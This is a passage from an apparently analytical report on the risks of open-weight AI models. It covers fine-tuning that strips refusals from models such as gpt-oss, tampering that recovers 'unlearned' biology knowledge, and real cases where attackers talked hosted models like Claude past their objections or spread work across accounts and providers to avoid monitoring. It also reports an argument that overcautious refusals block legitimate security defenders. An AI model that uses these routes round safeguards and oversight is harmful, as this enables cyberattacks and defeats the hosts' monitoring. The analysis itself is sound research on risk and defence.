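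The estimates are rough. Over 32 models, the estimated number of last-layer activations was off by 23 per cent on average and exactly right for four. For models with at least three billion weights, the estimates of depth and total size were off by about half. The attack cost between 12 and 190 times as much as the 2024 one. It typically used around 400 billion tokens, which would cost $400,000 at an illustrative price of a dollar per million. All 32 models were open and had at most 30 billion weights, so nobody has yet shown how well the method works on the much larger models that companies sell.

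Getting a more exact copy of the last layer appears to be infeasible for large models. Finlayson and colleagues explain that a model rescales its last activations to a fixed length, which places them on a sphere, and that the last layer then stretches and rotates the sphere into an ellipse with as many dimensions as there are activations. Working out the ellipse from the model's scores would remove most of the ambiguity left by the 2024 attack. The researchers did this for a model with one million weights and 64 activations. The work grows with the sixth power of the number of activations, so a model with 4,096 of them would need 64⁶, or about 69 billion, times as much.

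The size of a company's model is a trade secret worth protecting, but it is almost useless to someone planning a fraud. A person who wants a closed model's abilities gets much further by distilling their own model from large numbers of its replies. The leaks show that a host can reveal some parameters by accident, but no method found so far lets someone with grey-box access obtain a working model.

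### Flaws that models share

Knowledge about a model helps only people who can act on it, but acting on it takes little. Anyone with an account can send a prompt, so people with ordinary hosted access can use knowledge that leads to better jailbreaks. If open and closed models share weaknesses, as Bengio and colleagues warn they might, people could also find a closed model's flaws by inspecting an open one. They add that these flaws are harder to find by running the closed model, because its provider monitors and controls its use. The possibility of shared weaknesses is the more serious objection, though they do not quantify it.

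In the worked example, which uses invented figures, suppose that inspection raised the chance that an unmodified model complies from 0.2 to 0.8, the figure for a skilled writer of jailbreaks. The chance that a harmful project succeeds would then rise from 0.02 to 0.08 under the strict host and from 0.18 to 0.72 under the weak host. Inspection would add nothing for someone who holds the weights and can modify them, because fine-tuning already raises the chance of compliance to 0.95.

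Inspection would matter again if a developer published weights that nobody could modify. People who downloaded the weights could still read every internal value, so their chance of success might be 0.8 instead of 0.2. Preventing modification would then lower the risk by 0.15, not 0.75. A developer who wants to know how much tamper resistance reduces risk therefore has to test the model against people who have studied its internals, as well as people who only prompt it.

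Shared flaws also make marginal risk harder to assess. If people use an open model to find weaknesses in another company's hosted model, the harm occurs on the hosted model, so a developer who assesses only what its own release can do will miss it. The size of the effect presumably depends on how similar the two models are. The host can at least fix its own model for all its users at once.

### What defenders gain

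People who repair models need the same knowledge. Charnock and colleagues argue that testers who can only sample replies may miss dangerous capabilities, and that access to activations lets them search more effectively. Even access to log-probabilities helps. If a model has a one in ten thousand chance of beginning its reply with a particular word, a tester needs about ten thousand samples on average to see that word once, but can read its probability from a single query. Outside auditors therefore ask for access to internals. An open-weight release gives everyone that access, though Bengio and colleagues caution that this doesn't guarantee anyone will find a harmful flaw.

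The ellipse also has a defensive use. A provider could give a trusted checker only the last layer of its model, which is far too little to run it. The checker could then confirm that a set of log-probabilities came from that model and not from a cheaper substitute. When Finlayson and colleagues tested this on four open-weight models, each model's outputs were several orders of magnitude closer to its own ellipse than to any other. Anyone able to check an output could also fake one, so the provider would have to trust the checker.

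An experiment by Fedzechkina and colleagues at Apple shows why outputs alone are not enough for some safety questions. They gave three open models, each with 7 to 11 billion weights, pictures of simple scenes and asked for a one-word answer on whether a certain object was present. Then they trained small classifiers to guess other facts about the picture from either the model's activations or its highest logits. From the activations, the classifiers recovered nearly everything, including the colours and number of background objects that the question never mentioned. The top two logits held mostly information relevant to the answer, such as whether the picture was blurred. With more logits, the classifiers could also tell the size and material of the object in question and, less reliably, some features of the other objects.

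If a company lets customers ask yes-or-no questions about private images and its interface also returns logits, those logits can reveal more about the images than the answers do. The classifiers used to extract this information needed training pictures with known contents, so an attacker would have to know what to look for, and larger commercial models may behave differently. The researchers could judge how much the logits revealed only by comparing them with the activations, which they could read because the models' weights were public.

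## Modifying a model's parameters

People who find a weakness by inspecting a model can exploit it most directly by changing the weights. This can remove the model's built-in safeguards, so that it answers requests it used to refuse. It can also add knowledge or skills the model lacked, or specialise it for one task, often making it worse at others.

Removing a model's refusals gives access to what it has already learned but adds no new abilities. A language model gets most of its knowledge from the text in its original training, and developers teach it to refuse harmful requests afterwards. Refusal training changes the model's replies but leaves most of that knowledge in place. Adding a new ability requires examples of it, enough expertise to tell good examples from bad ones, and the computing power to train on them.

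Suppose one model has learned a lot of toxicology and another has learned none, but both refuse to discuss poisons. They look alike to a user. Once someone removes the refusals, the first model gives expert answers and the second gives made-up ones.

Specialising a model usually adds some ability, though not always the intended one. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, OpenAI, 2025) points out that training a model for ordinary science or security work can also give it harmful skills.

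### The case against built-in safeguards

The usual reason for distrusting refusals in open-weight models is a short argument.

1. The only safeguards sure to stay with a model after someone downloads it are the ones in its weights.
2. Whoever holds the weights can change them.
3. Changing them enough to remove the safeguards is cheap.
4. Those safeguards therefore restrain only people who are willing to keep them.

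The first two premises follow directly from having the weights. But if a developer leaves dangerous material out of the training data, an attacker has to add the missing knowledge, which is much harder than removing a refusal. Results so far are mixed on whether such gaps last. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering out whole fields of science can leave a durable gap, while filtering out narrow topics or toxic language does not.

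The third premise is an empirical claim, and the figures usually quoted for it are old. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reports that one team undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B, which has 70 billion weights, for under $200 of computing, and that another team needed roughly a hundred examples. Reflection AI's newer open-weight model, Beam, has 501 billion weights, about seven times as many, according to the company's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Larger models cost more to retrain, but even a hundredfold increase would keep the cost under $20,000, which a criminal group could afford.

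Researchers have tried to make harmful modification harder by training models to resist it. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, tested six such defences on four open-weight models. The usual tests stop the attack after a fixed amount of training, but someone who holds the weights can keep training, so the researchers continued the attacks past that point. In all 72 runs the defended model ended up more harmful than it was at release. The defences did sometimes hinder attackers, as one kept harmfulness low on one model and some attacks succeeded only by making the model worse in general. Because a model that answers every question badly is of little use to a criminal, *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for testing how well safeguards survive tampering, scores a modified model's usefulness as well as its harmfulness.

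The evidence supports the claim that removing refusals is cheap, at least for someone who knows how to fine-tune a model. Bengio and colleagues note that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to do it. Of the six attributes on Zhang's list, technical sophistication probably matters more here than money.

If anything, built-in safeguards are weaker than the conclusion implies. The MAIAM paper also cites an experiment by Qi and colleagues in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened a model's safety training. A hospital that trains a downloaded model on its own records could therefore lose some of the model's refusals even if it wants to keep them.

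*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that none of this is specific to open weights. It cites an experiment that compromised a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Restricting downloads does not fix this weakness where a host sells fine-tuning. The low price also weakens the MAIAM paper's claim that removing safety training is far cheaper when the weights are public. But a host can examine the training data and monitor the modified model. Although the experiment shows that hosted fine-tuning needs controls, it does not show that releasing the weights adds no risk.

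### Modification as a way of testing models

If attackers can modify a model, testers can modify it first. Most safety tests search for prompts that produce harmful replies, but the worst reply a tester finds is only a lower bound on the worst reply the model can give. Structural engineers handle a similar problem by loading a building far beyond the weight it will carry. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to language models by modifying them.

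Researchers trained copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight Meta model with 8 billion weights, to lose knowledge about biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses, a process called unlearning. They used eight methods and included one model from an earlier team, for a total of 65 models. They tried to recover the knowledge with five kinds of attack that change only the prompt and six that change the weights or the activations. They measured success with a multiple-choice test on which random guessing scores about 25 per cent.

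The original model scored 70 per cent. The best model from each of the eight unlearning methods scored between 24 and 32 per cent, so the knowledge seemed to be gone on an ordinary test. The most effective prompts raised these scores only to between 27 and 39 per cent, but the most effective tampering raised seven of the eight to between 57 and 71 per cent. The eighth reached only 36 per cent, but unlearning had left it barely able to hold a conversation.

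Recovery was also fast. No fine-tuning attack used more than 16 updates to the weights, and a single update raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. Sixty-four examples are too few to teach a model a whole branch of biology, and no model ended up meaningfully above the original 70 per cent. Both facts suggest that unlearning had hidden the knowledge without erasing it. Tse and colleagues report that researchers have broken leading unlearning methods with as few as ten unrelated examples, which could not have contained the missing facts.

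Che and colleagues also tested whether tampering can predict what prompts alone might achieve, which would make it useful for testing hosted models too. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks. The UK AI Security Institute then supplied prompt attacks that most of the team had never seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat those on 60 of the 65. A developer can therefore use fine-tuning attacks to get a cautious estimate of what a future jailbreak might get out of the model.

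Every model in the study was derived from the same 8-billion-weight original, and larger models may behave differently. The researchers repeated the work with nine models that other people had trained to refuse or comply. Tampering again defeated all the safety training, but nine models were too few to show whether tampering reliably predicts the success of prompts.

Developers have not always run such tests. Che and colleagues note that Meta's published safety work for Llama 2 and Llama 3 did not mention tampering. Expert opinion has since moved towards requiring them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to include malicious fine-tuning.

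### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI assessed how capable a determined attacker could make it. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with strong machine-learning skills, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train it much further.

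The researchers then acted as this attacker and modified the model in both ways described above. To remove refusals, they trained it further, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. With only mild adjustment, its refusal rate fell to nearly 0 per cent, and it kept its scores on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. To add ability, they trained one version in biology and another in hacking. They trained the biology version on specialist questions, using a web browser, with extra training in finding errors in laboratory protocols, where the model lagged furthest behind experts. They trained the hacking version on 264 puzzles from security competitions, using a browser and a command line.

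OpenAI compared the results with those of three open-weight models that were already public (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and of o3, its own closed model. For biology it used a version of o3 without refusals, to approximate what a skilled jailbreaker could get from a hosted model. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which its safety rules treat a model as able to give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

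| Biology test | What the model has to do | Modified gpt-oss against o3 | Modified gpt-oss against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Write long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | Lower | Level with all three |
| Tacit Knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions on know-how that is hard to look up | One point higher | Level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Find errors in laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
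| TroubleshootingBench | Diagnose faults in protocols that are not online | Lower | Clearly above |

The free-response test shows the effect of removing refusals most clearly. The released model scored zero because it refused every question, while the modified model scored above the human experts' reference score of about 20 per cent. On debugging protocols, the modified model scored below the experts even after the extra training. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risk, ran four more tests. On average, the modified model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than a version of DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

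Modification barely improved performance in cybersecurity. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In five simulated computer networks that required a multi-step attack, every model scored zero unless it received hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals could not help. Browsing helped little, because the modified model didn't try it 74 per cent of the time and found something useful only 4 per cent of the time. Most failures came from general problems, such as giving up on a promising approach too early or wasting time on slow commands, which training on a few hundred hacking puzzles did not fix.

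Repeated attempts might help more. Wallace and colleagues estimated that a model would solve 75 per cent of the professional puzzles if allowed 367 attempts at each. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay hidden on a live network probably could not.

The researchers attribute most of the gain in biology to removing refusals and adding the browser. This matters for the distinction between exposing a model's abilities and adding new ones. The expensive work with specialist data contributed less than those two changes, even though many amateurs have removed refusals from other models and anyone can connect a browser.

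OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what the public already had, and the results contributed to its decision to release the model. The comparison with open-weight rivals is more convincing than it looks because the rivals did not get the same malicious training. The study therefore understates what an attacker could do with them and, if anything, overstates how much gpt-oss added.

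The comparison with o3 is weaker support because it assumes that a jailbreaker can get everything out of a hosted model. A strict host, such as the one in the worked example, would block most attempts, so a downloadable model slightly worse than o3 could still add a lot of risk. The reassuring result therefore depends on how well hosts stop jailbreaks, which the study did not measure.

The researchers may also have underestimated what the model could do. They had little specialist data, used simple tools, and did not try retraining the model on the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out. One result suggests that such retraining might not help much. The closed model o4-mini had seen about twice as much biology in its original training, yet it scored about the same as gpt-oss on biology tests once neither model refused requests. Most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for steps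 in making a weapon, and nobody checked the answers in a laboratory.

A developer that evaluates its own model has an interest in the outcome, though SecureBio's outside tests help. The bigger problem is that a 2025 verdict on gpt-oss doesn't carry over to stronger models. Wallace and colleagues expected that, at the current pace, even small open-weight models might eventually reach the "High" level. The *TamperBench* paper reports that leading closed-model developers have since warned that their models may be crossing such thresholds, with open-weight models only months behind.

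### Models that refuse less to begin with

In 2026, Reflection AI assessed Beam's marginal risk by comparing it with 12 other open-weight models, including gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K3. The company ran its biology tests with the models' refusals in place. The results show the extent of the refusals that modification could remove, but they don't answer OpenAI's question about a modified model.

A SecureBio benchmark contains 398 high-risk biology requests that a general-purpose model should refuse. Muse Glimmer, a Meta model, refused 77.1 per cent, Beam 64.6 per cent and gpt-oss-120b 61.3 per cent. None of the other ten models refused more than 35.9 per cent. In the worked example, where an unmodified model complies with probability 0.2, modification adds 0.75 to the chance of success on a private machine. If the unmodified model complies with probability 0.64, modification adds only 0.31. Many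 current open-weight models already refuse so few of these requests that removing their refusals matters much less than the argument about built-in safeguards implies.

These percentages are approximate, because the benchmark counts any substantive attempt as compliance, even a wrong or incomplete one, and refusal rates vary with the questions. Beam refused or redirected 83.3 per cent of harmful requests about biological weapons in Reflection AI's own test suite. gpt-oss-120b refused everything in OpenAI's free-response test, but well under two thirds of requests in this benchmark.

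Many models now have the knowledge that refusals withhold. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, all 13 models scored between 48.3 and 61 per cent, above SecureBio's reference score of 31 per cent for expert biologists. Removing the refusals from one more such model gives people little that they couldn't get from the others.

A model that can answer test questions may still not be much help to a beginner. Reflection AI gave 20 people without scientific training five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Half used a pre-launch version of Beam and half used Kimi K3. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85 per cent of that group's total. Reflection AI concluded that neither model gave novices material help, but with 20 participants and one outlier, the trial can't rule out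 that a few people benefit a great deal. It also compared only the two models, so it can't show how much removing either model's refusals would add.

### Copies that other people have modified

For expert knowledge, modification mostly brings out knowledge the model already has, and further obstacles remain between a good answer and any harm. Producing synthetic child sexual abuse imagery is itself the harm, so no laboratory work or other difficult step has to follow. Casper and colleagues, citing the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse material from the internet, report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for producing such material synthetically. The two risks need separate estimates, because evidence that modification adds little risk in biology doesn't show that it adds little for imagery.

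In both cases, a person can use a modified model without knowing how to modify one. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and cite others tuned for malicious tasks. Bengio and colleagues' point that most users lack the skill to remove safeguards is therefore less reassuring than it seems. The argument's third premise, that removal is cheap, needs to be true for only one person who is willing to share the result.

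The worked example uses invented figures to show how much sharing a modified model can matter. Suppose 10,000 people have a harmful project and a private copy of a model, and 100 of them know how to modify it. If nobody does, 2,000 projects succeed. If the 100 modify their own copies and keep them private, 2,075 succeed, an increase of 75. If one of them publishes a modified copy and everyone uses it, 9,500 succeed, a further increase of 7,425. If the original model already complies 64 per cent of the time, sharing adds about 3,070 successful projects, still roughly a hundred times as many as private modification does.

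The calculation assumes that everyone can find the modified copy and run it. Hardware costs still prevent some people from running it, and platforms can take down modified versions, as Kapoor and colleagues urged for those that produce sexual images of real people. Users also have to trust whoever made the copy. Casper and colleagues warn that when many people modify a model in turn, any one of them could insert hidden harmful behaviour, and someone who downloads a stranger's modified model to commit fraud has little recourse if this happens.

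## Running a model without the developer watching

In the worked example, the chance that nobody stops a harmful project rises from 0.1 to 1 when the model runs unobserved. Both figures are invented. A real host's success in stopping such projects depends on its ability to see requests and replies, to refuse a request or withhold a reply, and to identify the sender through an account, a payment or an identity check. It also depends on the host's ability to ban the user afterwards, report them to the authorities or warn the victims.

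These abilities depend on one another. A filter can't screen text that the host never receives, and a ban achieves little if the person can open another account.

Suppose a host has a 1 per cent chance of flagging each request in a harmful project. Someone who needs ten requests escapes notice about 90 per cent of the time, while someone who needs 500 does so less than 1 per cent of the time. Hosts should therefore be much better at catching long automated campaigns than at catching a person who wants a few answers. But this holds only if the host can tell that the requests come from the same person. Someone who spreads 500 requests evenly over 50 accounts that the host can't link would lose only about five of them.

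### What survives in four hard cases

| Arrangement | Seeing requests | Refusing them | Knowing who sent them | Acting afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded copy at home | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Downloaded copy on a rented cloud | Lost in practice | Lost | Cloud company knows who pays | Cloud company can close the account |
| Open-weight model on a third party's service | Service has it, developer doesn't | Service decides | Service knows the account | Service can ban, but the user can go elsewhere |
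| Closed model under a no-logging contract | Only as requests pass through | Kept | Kept | Weakened, because there is no record |

When someone uses a downloaded copy of a model at home to commit a crime, the police or the victim's security staff may still notice it, but they must do so without help from whoever supplied the model.

A cloud company that rents out machines doesn't normally look at what its customers compute on them. It can shut down a machine when a victim complains, but the customer can then load the same copy of the model onto another company's machine. The company's payment records also do little to identify a customer who used a stolen card.

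When a third party serves an open-weight model, the amount of oversight depends on how much that company wants to spend on it. A user the company bans can look for a more permissive service that runs the same weights. Developers of closed models also sell through other companies' clouds, but they can set the same conditions for every cloud.

AI companies offer some business customers a contract that forbids keeping logs, often under the name "zero data retention". The host can still check each request as it arrives, refuse it and close the account. But if a victim complains a month later, the host has no logs to search. It also can't combine weak signs of misuse over time unless the contract lets it keep the results of its automatic checks. A closed model running on a customer's own sealed machines could leave the developer with even less oversight.

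Businesses that sign no-logging contracts are usually easier to identify than ordinary users, which partly makes up for the missing records. But someone using a stolen key may be posing as one of these businesses. Express Computer's *AI attacks are no longer experimental* (2026) describes criminals deliberately collecting the keys that companies use to reach AI services. If the key belongs to a customer with a no-logging contract, the attacker's use isn't logged either.

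### What hosts have caught and missed

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented case of a host's monitoring catching misuse. In mid-September 2025 the company noticed a group using its Claude model to break into computer networks. It calls the group GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsored it. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work, while people mainly chose the targets and approved the important steps.

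Refusals did not stop the group. Its members claimed to work for legitimate security firms and to be testing their clients' defences. Most of their requests looked harmless individually, even though they were part of a harmful project. Anthropic says the sustained activity eventually led to the attack's detection. At its peak the group sent several requests per second, far faster than a person could type.

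By then the group had broken into a handful of its targets. Claude had searched databases, collected passwords and sorted stolen information by its intelligence value. Anthropic also found signs that the group had passed its access to other teams. Over ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified the affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Warning the victims mattered because banning accounts could not undo what the group had already done. Anthropic later improved its filters for hacking and began developing systems to detect such campaigns earlier.

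The worked example assumes a campaign is either stopped completely or not at all, but the host stopped this campaign after several intrusions had succeeded and before most of the others had. If the group had run a downloaded model, no host would have seen the requests, and the victims would have had to discover the intrusions themselves.

Anthropic is the only source for most of this, and it has an interest in showing that its monitoring works. Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* (2025) reported that no independent agency had confirmed the Chinese state's involvement, which the Chinese embassy denied. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, praised the disclosure but asked how Anthropic had become aware of the attack. Anthropic answered that the attack went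 on for a long time, which gives other hosts little guidance on what to look for.

About six weeks after Anthropic published that report, another attacker began targeting the Mexican government. The Straits Times' *AI now carries out cyberattacks with little human input* (2026) describes how one person used Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into nine agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026 and reach about 400 million records. Claude repeatedly questioned the requests and asked for proof of authorisation, but the attacker got around its objections. According to Express Computer, researchers learned what had happened only after they recovered material from servers the attacker controlled.

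Neither account says that a host stopped the campaign. Splitting the work may have helped the attacker, since Claude did the break-ins while GPT-4.1 analysed the stolen data, and each company could see only what its own model did. Anthropic acknowledges the same limit in its report on GTG-1002, saying it can see only how people use Claude.

OpenAI had described its safeguards in December 2025, when it warned that its future models could pose a high cybersecurity risk. ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use* quotes the company as relying on access controls, monitoring, detection and response systems, and a threat intelligence programme. These correspond closely to the four abilities, but the list doesn't show how often the safeguards work.

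One case suggests that developers miss some serious misuse. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* reports that a company selling hacking software consulted ChatGPT during an attack on a Western think tank. Researchers found out because the company had left thousands of screenshots on a public shared drive. OpenAI replied that it was committed to identifying and disrupting attempts to abuse its models.

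Knowing who sends requests may be the weakest of the four. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying* reports Anthropic's claim that three Chinese companies used 24,000 fraudulent accounts for 16 million exchanges with Claude, to train their own models on the replies. In one case, a single operation controlled more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed its requests with ordinary ones. Anthropic eventually recognised the pattern because the requests were numerous, repetitive and narrowly focused.

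Resellers also hide users' identities from the developer. TechRadar's *The great AI Irony* (2026) cites research by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab on services that openly resell access to Claude for as little as a tenth of the official price. Anthropic may see everything their customers send without learning who they are.

### The DeepSeek campaign in 14 countries

On 29 October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike reported that Vapor Panda, a hacking group it links to China, had used a DeepSeek model against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries in 11 days. The group used ARTEX, a free security-testing tool that lets a language model plan and carry out an intrusion. The targets included foreign ministries, telecom companies and American defence firms. According to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), CrowdStrike confirmed activity inside nine organisations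 but told the news site CyberScoop that the group had broken into about 140, a number that includes cases in which it had only moderate confidence.

DeepSeek offers a hosted service and also publishes its weights, so what the campaign shows depends on which one Vapor Panda used. If the group ran a downloaded copy, DeepSeek could not have seen the requests or cut the group off, and the campaign is an example of the danger of unobserved use. If the group used the hosted service, DeepSeek had all four abilities and either noticed nothing or did nothing. In that case, the campaign shows what a weak host permits, and keeping the weights private would not have prevented it.

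The published accounts don't settle whether the group ran the model itself or used a hosted one, but hosted use looks more likely. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that the group also used "a second commercial LLM". ARTEX has no model of its own and relies on outside ones, which the FBI describes as external providers in an alert of 13 November, summarised in Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026).

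Other ARTEX campaigns also seem to have used hosted models. Spider's Web's *Program sam szuka otwartych drzwi w internecie* (2026) reports that the security company Check Point examined an attack on ten services that distribute iPhone apps unofficially. The agents processed about 36 billion tokens, and Check Point put the cost of the models at between $700 and $1,500, or two to four cents per million tokens, which looks like the price of a cheap hosted service. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) adds that Amazon found a campaign in which attackers used stolen keys, which people running their own copies don't need, to pay for the model that was searching for more keys.

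None of this proves how Vapor Panda ran its model. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* notes that ARTEX works with any service that uses OpenAI's programming interface. Software that provides this interface can run on a person's own machine, so the group could have run the DeepSeek weights itself or used a third party's copy.

The evidence on ARTEX suggests that many attackers don't need privacy. The FBI attributes the popularity of DeepSeek's cheaper Flash models to their abilities, low cost and lack of visible guardrails when the user presents the work as security testing. IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) reports that Check Point gained access to ten ARTEX control panels that their owners had left exposed. Safeguards intervened only when an operator used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and that operator then switched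 to more permissive Chinese models.

A strict host can drive attackers away without stopping them, because a person who can choose among several services faces only the oversight of the most permissive one whose model is good enough for the project. In the worked example, unobserved use adds 0.18 to the chance of success compared with using the strict host, but only 0.02 compared with using the weak one. As long as weak hosts offer capable models, 0.02 is closer to the truth for anyone willing to switch. If those hosts improved their monitoring while the weights stayed public, the 0.18 figure would apply again.

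Strict hosts still hinder attackers to some extent. An NDTV article quotes Charles Li, an analyst at the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5, as saying that Western models are in high demand but that their guardrails take far more effort to bypass. If Western models are also more capable, an attacker who switches away from them loses some capability.

Some Chinese developers have changed what they release. Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg in November 2026 that Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the hacking abilities of their latest models. Alibaba released the newest version of its flagship Qwen model without the weights. Ding and Anderson link these decisions to a Chinese government proposal to ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. Developers have to take such precautions before release because they can't monitor a model after publishing its weights.

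### Why known cases are a poor guide

Nobody can calculate how often oversight works from the known cases alone. By September 2026 Anthropic had labeled at least 37 groups of the same kind as GTG-1002, but there is no count of the groups it missed.

The known cases are also an unrepresentative sample. According to Metro Libre's *Un solo ciberdelincuente hackea 9 agencias gubernamentales* (2026), Check Point said that every incident in one of its reports came to light through the attacker's mistakes or an AI provider's monitoring, never through the victims' own controls. Check Point sells security products, so it benefits from the impression that ordinary defences fail, but other discoveries fit the pattern. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike learned of ARTEX attacks on South Korean banks partly because the attackers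 had left their files open to the public. Help Net Security's *Chinese hacker used DeepSeek to launch autonomous cyberattacks on vulnerable servers* (2026) describes a hacker whose AI agent misconfigured a file server and exposed the whole operation.

When someone runs a downloaded model, the provider can't monitor its use, so investigators have to wait for a mistake or trace the attack from its effects. Misuse of downloaded models is therefore probably more common than the number of known cases suggests. But this doesn't show that it is very common, because there would also be few known cases if attackers mostly found hosted services convenient enough.

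### When oversight blocks the defenders

Hosts also stop people who mean no harm. In July 2026, a commercial model's safeguards blocked Hugging Face's investigation of the break-in, and the company turned to the open-weight GLM 5.2. The Indian Express guessed that the commercial model was probably Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026), who writes for the networking company Cisco's security research group, Talos, argues that the obstruction burdens defenders but not attackers. An investigator may need a model to take apart malicious software or explain how an attack works, and a filter can easily mistake either request for preparation for an attack. He says the switch to GLM 5.2 delayed Hugging Face's response. Hugging Face could switch because its business is hosting open-weight models, and most organisations lack that expertise.

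Hugging Face needed a model that would answer, but it didn't need to run that model unobserved, so GLM 5.2 on a third party's service might have worked as well. A host could also refuse fewer requests when it knows more about the person asking. Anthropic has taken this approach with Mythos Preview, which Ding and Anderson say it offers only to selected organisations for defensive security work. An organisation that hasn't arranged such access in advance may be unable to get it during an attack.

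Bianco argues more generally that a company that depends on a hosted model lets the host decide, possibly during an emergency, what its security team may ask. He recommends that organisations measure how often their models refuse legitimate work and keep an alternative ready. A copy on the organisation's own machines is the most dependable alternative, because no host can later tighten the rules. Bianco points out that attackers can obtain the same model, and he thinks they already pick models that don't refuse them. On that view, filters on hosted models mainly hold back defenders, which goes further than the evidence. Filters also hold back attackers who prefer the best hosted models, and GTG-1002 lost its accounts because Anthropic was watching.

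### The case for privacy

Most people who want privacy have nothing criminal to hide. A host can't offer privacy only to honest users, because it identifies the dishonest ones by looking at what everyone sends. The records it keeps can also leak. In January 2025 a researcher at the cloud security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet. Computer Weekly's *DeepSeek API, chat log exposure a 'rookie' cyber error* reports that it held a large amount of chat history in plain text, along with secret keys. A no-logging contract protects users of a closed model from such leaks, but the customer still has to trust the host to honour it.

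Users can't always tell where their requests go either. Anthropic alleged in September 2026 that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed their customers' requests to Claude through fake accounts and presented the replies as their own. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026), the requests included sensitive military and government data. If the allegation is true, Anthropic received data that those customers thought they were sending only to Moonshot or DeepSeek.

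Governments have the same worry about foreign hosts. *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban* (Chan, 2026) reports that American officials objected that DeepSeek's servers are in China and that the Chinese state could obtain sensitive data. China's Ministry of State Security has warned Chinese users that services reselling American models may keep their data, according to TechRadar. A copy of the same weights on a ministry's own offline machines would send no data to either country, though officials might still distrust how the developer had trained the model.

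A private copy protects its owner only if the owner sets it up properly. IT Brew's *Cyberattackers taking inventory of exposed LLMs* (2026) describes unknown parties scanning the internet for models that companies run themselves and have left open to anyone. They ask each one how many states the United States has, to check whether a model is there and identify it. Researchers warn that intruders could use such a model to extract confidential company information. Intruders could also use it for their own purposes at the company's expense, and anyone who traced the activity would find the company's machine.

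## Running a model without limits on volume

Monitoring how a person uses a model is separate from limiting how much they use it. One host can record every request and still sell a customer as many as they will pay for, while another can keep no records but allow each account only 50 requests an hour. A person running their own copy is subject to neither the records nor the quota, but hardware, electricity and money still limit how much text they can produce.

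| Limit | Where it applies | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Price per token | Hosted service | Stolen cards and keys, which pass the bill to someone else |
| Rate limit | Hosted service | Extra accounts, or a second host |
| Account ban | Hosted service | New accounts |
| Hardware | Own machines | More money, or a smaller model |
| Electricity | Own machines | Little needed for small models |
| Rental price and supply | Rented machines | Older chips, or a fall in demand |

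*Beyond Release* suggests that the cost of producing large amounts of output may deter some malicious users, but only if they pay it themselves. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes extortionists who stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

### What a token costs

For someone running a model on rented machines, the cost of text is

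cost per million tokens = (hourly rent × 1,000,000) ÷ (tokens per second × 3,600)

Suppose someone rents eight accelerators, the specialised chips that run large models, at $2 an hour each, or $16 an hour in total. If the chips together produce 4,000 tokens a second, they make 14.4 million tokens an hour, so a million tokens cost $16 ÷ 14.4, or about $1.11.

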